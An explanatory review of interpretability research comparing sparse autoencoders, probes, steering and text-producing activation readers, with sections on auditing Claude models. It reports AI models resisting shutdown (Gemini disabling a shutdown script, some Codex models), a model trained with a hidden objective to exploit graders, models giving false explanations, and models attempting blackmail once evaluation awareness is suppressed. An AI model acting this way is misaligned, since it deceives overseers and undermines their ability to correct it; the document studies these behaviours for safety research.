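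The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, when a ready-made list of concepts might make up for poor data. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, with classes of very unequal size, and with wrong labels on up to half the examples. On average, SAEs did not help in any of these conditions. They also tried eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples, and logistic regression generally performed better.

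One of those eight shows how an interpretable feature can mislead. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. It did not activate on the French phrase. The description fitted every English example, so reading it would not have revealed that the feature was tied to one language.

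Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when every method read just the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt while the baselines still read one token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also draw on the whole prompt, through an attention-weighted probe. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

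SAEs did better in a few cases. One involved a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. When the labels were corrected, a single SAE feature was about as accurate overall as logistic regression. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences that had been mislabeled, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. The feature existed before anyone fitted a classifier to the original labels, which may be why it did not reproduce the errors in them.

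### Steering towards a chosen concept

Researchers also hoped that SAEs would provide cleaner directions for steering. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), an early comparison by Usha Bhalla and colleagues, used a common framework to compare SAEs, probes and two "lens" methods, which translate activations into words. The lens methods were better than SAEs and probes at simple interventions, but steering often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better.

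A much larger comparison followed in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, one of 2 billion parameters and one of 9 billion. Each method had to detect a concept in text and make the model bring it into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

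score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing in the concept if the text becomes gibberish.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
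| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference of means beat the SAEs on both tasks, though its lead in steering was modest: it did better than the SAE feature on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, in line with Sadeghi and Becker's results. Prompting, which doesn't edit the activations directly, was far ahead of both.

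The SAE scores partly reflect bad descriptions of the features. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Counting words detected the concepts almost as well as any other method. Most of the concepts must therefore have been easy to recognise from vocabulary, so the benchmark provides little evidence about detecting states such as deception.

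Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched SAE features to tags, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

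This shows that some SAE features work well for steering, but the test was easier than the one Wu and colleagues ran. They fixed the list of concepts first and then tested how well each method steered towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had already found a well-matched feature, and compared the results with LoRA's score on a different list. A developer who needs to control a particular state can't switch to another one that has a better-matched feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs for steering was that nobody would have to label anything.

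A later benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that steering with a difference of means scored 84.5 when the difference was calculated from ordinary activations and 42.3 when it was calculated from SAE features. They caution that the two methods steered at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

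### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting does well on AxBench because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is a less promising way to suppress evaluation awareness, since a model that identifies a scenario as a likely test may also discount an instruction to treat it as real. Anthropic faced evaluation awareness in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of its tests uses 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

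Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test of whether this awareness explained the good behaviour. Researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, ten of which were SAE features. They found four of these features without specifying what to look for, by comparing the finished model with an earlier version and picking out features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. These included features for fake or suspicious content and for fiction. The four directions that didn't come from an SAE were much simpler. Each was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

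Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For some directions, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the situations. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random SAE features. This had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and caused no misbehaviour, so the result wasn't simply due to disturbing the model.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, ahead of SAE features. The margin is weak evidence. Most of the directions that had any effect produced misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of cases, and a difference between five and eight cases in a hundred could easily be chance. The researchers also scaled the two kinds of vector differently. In longer simulated conversations, the directions that increased several kinds of concerning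 behaviour included both an SAE feature and a vector from a pair of prompts. Still, a vector specified by two sentences did at least roughly as well as features from an SAE that had to be trained first, so training an SAE is hard to justify if control is the only aim.

The 8% figure may also differ from how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the situations were real. Steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or the vector may have contained something related to ethics as well as testing. Anthropic considers the second possibility less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The effect also varied between tests. Steering made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in only one or a few of 50 situations that tempted it to sabotage research, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% without steering. Steering produced no misbehaviour in a test involving financial crimes.

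The researchers did all this without knowing the mechanism, and they suggest looking for circuits. In an earlier version of the model, the four features from their search distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance when the model hadn't mentioned testing. So suppressing these features can influence behaviour, but the features explain little of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

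Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In the comparisons so far, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect or change. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to please the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting flaws in how they grade. Part of the training data was invented documents describing these flaws. Four teams who knew none of this then had to work out what was wrong with the model.

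Three teams found the objective, using between them SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. It lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered, though the result is often taken as a success for interpretability. Google DeepMind points out that a small share of the documents in the dataset were obviously suspicious, and that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning also worked well.

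SAEs were useful here because a team could see which features were active when the model behaved oddly and trace them back to the documents. But a real model might acquire a bad objective from rewards, without any document that describes it. Searching the data would then find nothing, and it is unclear whether SAE features would help.

### When a model won't explain itself

A hidden objective is a weak test of interpretability if prompting the model is enough to reveal it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to control for this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to give yes-or-no answers according to secret rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether anyone is logging its actions. The rule depends on one to four of these facts. They trained some copies to explain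 their rule correctly and others to give a confident explanation that named the wrong facts. The rest had no training in explaining their rule.

An AI agent then saw ten examples of a model's answers, usually with the output of one other tool, and had to predict the model's answers to new questions.

| What the agent saw besides the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
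|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any tool for examining its internals when the model explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. Gradients show how much a small change in each fact would affect the answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help, and in several cases the agent did slightly worse with them than with the examples alone.

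The prediction accuracies understate how useful the gradient methods were for finding which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts named in each agent's proposed rule matched those in the real rule, penalising both omissions and false additions. For models with no training in explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of that advantage disappeared in the predictions because the agent also had to work out exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70, from only ten examples.

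They also looked at why the other tools failed. In one scenario, whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but at most 2% of the variation in the SAE scores. Some of the SAE scores mainly reflected which fact the model was reading about. The model represents all ten facts but uses only a few, and the SAE scores did not show which ones it used.

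Access to the model's internals improved scores only slightly, even with the best method. A simple program without that access scored between 76.3% and 78.5% by assuming every rule was a decision tree and taking a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. Knowing the general form of the rule therefore helped almost as much as relevance patching, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that form. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the methods. It tried 78 variants, discarded those that used SAE features, and gained only one or two percentage points.

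*Pando* used existing SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 before anyone had taught it the secret rules, so there was no reason to expect their dictionaries to contain features for those rules. SAEs trained on the altered models might have done better. The result is also not a win for the measurement agenda. The main comparison included no trained probe, and the best tool for looking inside these models was relevance patching, which comes from the explanation agenda and was designed to find circuits efficiently.

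### How fair are these comparisons?

SAEs are one tool of the explanation agenda, and the current ones may not be very good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. If that is typical, a probe built on SAE features mostly uses the wrong features, and its failures would be weak evidence about how useful the right ones would be. They are even weaker evidence about circuits, which neither the harmful-intent comparison nor AxBench tested.

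Probes also have the advantage of being trained on labels for exactly the state being tested. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that a probe can score well on such a test without recovering the underlying variables. As the researchers increased the number of these variables in artificial data, a linear probe kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on unfamiliar combinations, while its score for recovering the variables fell to 0.07. That would be good enough for an alarm, but not for finding out what the model represents. Labels don't account for the whole gap between probes and SAEs, though. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each method's output, the SAEs still only matched the linear probes or did worse.

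Kantamneni and colleagues have a more basic doubt about their own test, which is that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might be only slightly better than raw activations for training a classifier. If so, a good explanation tool could do worse than raw activations in every test of this kind.

Most of the comparisons also name the target in advance, so they don't test discovery, which SAEs seem best at. Google DeepMind concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Its examples of discoveries include features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't, and evidence, found with cross-layer transcoders, that models plan ahead when they write. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this pattern. Simple pairs of prompts may have been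 the better controls, but the SAE search showed that features for fiction and fakery had grown stronger during training, though nobody had asked about either.

The size of this advantage is still disputed, because simpler methods can often lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, so a feature for punctuation separated the two groups surprisingly well. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, found that it was most active on punctuation, and realised that they could have discovered the flaw without the SAE.

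By then, though, they already knew what the flaw was. Punctuation is much easier to recognise as the problem in a list of high-scoring passages when an SAE feature has already suggested it. An SAE also splits a difference between two groups into several features that a person can check one by one, while a probe combines everything into a single score. A fairer test of discovery would give separate teams the same flawed dataset and different tools, without telling any of them what the flaw was.

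## Are written descriptions of activations measurements or explanations?

A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out what the feature means. Since late 2025, researchers have developed three methods that produce words directly. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, natural language autoencoders describe it, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. The results can read like an account of what the model was thinking, so it matters how far we can treat them as one.

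### Asking a model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and give it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark is a placeholder for one activation v from the original model. After the oracle's second layer, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

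h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the added vector is always as long as h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracle is then fine-tuned on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone they call for. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels.

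The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, yet the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model. In one test, 20 models had been trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading the models' internals. On three of four main tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only prompt the model.

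A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read anything from the activation beyond the nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports an independent test of the oracles released for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the testers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and then answers from that text. Anyone with the transcript could answer the same way. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out that about 600,000 of the training examples teach text inversion.

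Karvonen and colleagues had tried to rule out text inversion in one experiment. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name and so gave no clue to facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered questions about these facts correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, so they recovered a little of the hidden knowledge.

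*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests several improvements, including better conversational data and activations from several layers at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels. Anthropic had published a method built around such a task a month earlier.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

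loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

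This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early runs, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on short analyses in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far in its wording. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

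### Finding the words an activation favours

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second language model. It improves on the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies W_U, the matrix the model uses in its last step to turn the final activation into a score for each token. The logit lens works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction.

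Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. They calculate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final layer at that token and every later one (t′), then average over tokens and 1,000 texts:

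J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the later score for "spider" by 3 in one text, 2 in another and 1 in a third. The average is 2, so the lens ranks "spider" higher for activations along this direction. If the push had an effect in only one text out of a thousand, the average would be close to zero. The lens therefore identifies words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if the model never writes them in this text.

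Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens lists "spider" at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

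Gurnee and colleagues argue that these word-like directions work as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for the small amount of information that the brain makes available to many processes at once. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Claude identified the language as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude evidently used the swapped component to report the language but not to write in it.

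The workspace makes up a small part of the activations. For a typical concept, the part of its representation that the lens could express held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the much larger remainder was swapped. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

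*J-Lens* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, though GPT-2 is a small, old model and the lens was fitted on only 30 to 150 texts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a refinement called the J++ lens in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad ones. It also filters out spurious words and adopts the *R-lens*'s change to the gradient calculation, which gives clearer readings in early layers. The result is still one matrix per layer. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

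### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka. The autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

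The descriptions made the researchers suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages. They searched the training data and found examples of this. Without the descriptions, probably no one would have thought to build a probe for "the user is secretly Russian".

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model never mentioned. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for coding. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

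They took 4% as a rough noise floor and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

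The higher rates are convincing, but those just above 5% are not. With two flags in 50 transcripts, the true noise floor could easily be 1% or 10%. Flagging a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the procedure would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing.

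Nobody can check the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Steering Opus towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for instance turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chemist's request for help with a lab result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

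These checks don't fully distinguish a model's belief that it is being tested from its recognition of an exam format. The judge counted a description of a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) as awareness of being tested, and rewriting such a question removes both the format and the reason to suspect a test.

The method also misses cases. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Opus openly wrote that it suspected a test. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

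### The hidden objective without the documents

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents play Marks and colleagues' auditing game on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in automated graders. The earlier winners could search the training data for documents that revealed the objective, but some of the agents could not. The researchers trained both the autoencoder and an SAE only on general text.

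Agents identified the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining data, because they often found the documents that revealed the objective almost immediately.

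The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the results aren't comparable with earlier ones. The audits also succeeded only 15% of the time.

The verbalizer might also have drawn the motive from its own weights instead of the activation, because it began as a copy of the altered model and so contained what the documents had taught. Two findings make this less likely. First, an autoencoder trained at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned individual habits but not the flaws in graders, although a verbalizer drawing on its weights could have mentioned those flaws at either layer. Second, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens, a fixed matrix with no learned knowledge of the documents, to a model with this hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for prompts like "What is 17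 times 23?", but neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective.

### Readings in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their descriptions explanations, but by the standards of circuit research they are measurements. Each method, like a probe, reads what is present at one layer for one token or a few. An oracle needs a question, which can give away the expected answer, but the autoencoder and the lens don't, so they can reveal a state that nobody has named.

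That advantage partly disappears when a researcher wants a number. To calculate rates of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to name the state and write instructions for a judge. Gurnee and colleagues similarly chose the words "fictional" and "simulation" and compared the lens's scores for them with its scores for 100 unrelated words. This measure separated activations that the autoencoder method had flagged for evaluation awareness from the others with an AUROC of 0.853. Once someone has chosen what to look for, these tools need the same validation as a probe.

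Written descriptions of activations also leave out how the model computed a state and how it used that state. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, but the evidence for it came from an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

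The Jacobian lens comes closer to an explanation because researchers can swap the concepts it finds and see the answer change. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the lens's list at successively later layers. This shows the steps of the calculation but not how the model added or multiplied. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, makes the same distinction between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms.

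The autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Once fitted, the lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could screen far more text.

### When a description is fluent and false

A researcher can see exactly how each number in the activation contributed to a probe's score, because the score is a sum, but nobody can do this for a sentence from the verbalizer. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It was also first trained on another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

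Some of the content is certainly invented. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. To study such errors, the researchers had Haiku 4.5 pick out statements about the input text and check them. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details. For a passage about Korean history, for example, a description named a relevant historical source that the passage never mentioned. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

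Reconstruction is only a weak check on a description's accuracy and completeness. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements. More training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false statements. A description could also score well, accounting for 70% of an activation's variance, yet omit the part that drives what the model reports and reasons with, since the lens results suggest that this part is small.

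All these tests concern statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for statements about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore reads descriptions for their themes and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them. A model may also have states it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, and the autoencoder could miss these.

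Causal experiments can repair some of this. The researchers can edit a description, turn both versions back into activations, and steer with the difference:

Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

When Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", researchers edited the description of its activations, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though this worked only about half the time. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word.

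Their next experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. Neither word is a number, so the edit seems to have affected something that influences the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

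Even a clean result would not show that the original description of the model's belief was right, because adding a "penalty" direction might give the model a new belief either way. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. For the rabbit rhyme, this replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

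Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. The reviewer suggests a less interesting explanation, that the intervention may mainly have stopped the model from writing those words, and their absence changed what it did next. The reviewer still expects some real effect, because before the intervention the model hadn't attempted blackmail even in responses that didn't mention a test.

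The lens's lists can mislead, even though the lens can't invent a sentence. In a comment on the review, a reader reports using the lens to detect whether a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens did not find hidden behaviour in control examples that had none.

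Comparing the two tools is useful because they should fail in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent either the lens or the autoencoder, asked it to assess 18 statements about Opus 4.6, and scored its answers against the autoencoder study's findings. The agent did about equally well with either tool on four of six transcripts. The tools disagreed about the user who mentioned vodka: the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian from the start of the prompt, but the lens listed no Russian-related words before "vodka". The champagne experiment and the faulty training data favour the autoencoder, and the lens may have missed a concept that doesn't match a single token. But neither the experiment nor the training data shows what was in those early activations. A more direct test would be to remove the proposed "Russian" direction from them and see whether the model still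 replied in Russian.

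## Why have leading laboratories moved towards measurement, and who disagrees?

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop circuit research have made it a smaller part of their work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced the change on 1 December 2025. A year later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Some critics think the laboratories are giving up on explanation too early, while others think they should have given it up years ago.

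### What DeepMind learned from its SAE research

Nanda's team once aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would make any activation readable. It judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, and new designs kept improving on this. But Google DeepMind says these early results taught the team little about whether SAEs would do what it wanted, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be. The team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task, recognising harmful requests. They did worse than a plain probe, which gave the team a reason to work on other things.

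DeepMind's team now wants every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on an existing model that tracks progress towards a goal for future models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, researchers try to suppress the same behaviour in a current model, because the future ones can't be studied yet. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal, and lower reconstruction error would not. The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically.

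DeepMind also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. Its main example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a command-line environment. When told that it would be shut down before it had finished them all, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, because tools for examining the internals of such a large model required a lot of resources. The model seemed confused about which of two incompatible instructions to follow, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown, although its behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

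That is good evidence about Gemini, though perhaps not about other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind suspects that models trained heavily on code treat the script as a puzzle, but it can't check because the Codex models are closed.

DeepMind doubts that complete reverse engineering is achievable, partly because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, networks contain backup components, and readable models are costly to train. Another reason is that models now write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an answer can take thousands of passes through the network, each followed by a random choice of the next token.

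Meanwhile, models have begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as reward hacking and evaluation awareness.

The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It cares most about the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives in two to five years. But it says it would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long projects go faster when researchers can check them along the way. So expecting AGI to take decades isn't enough reason to reject the argument.

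DeepMind keeps much of the explanation agenda. It still wants to explain particular behaviours, and it calls reverse engineering one bet among several. It still likes SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, and recommends attribution graphs to anyone who can produce them easily. But it would judge ambitious research, like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

### Anthropic and the reasoning that models don't write

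Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by splitting them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going well.

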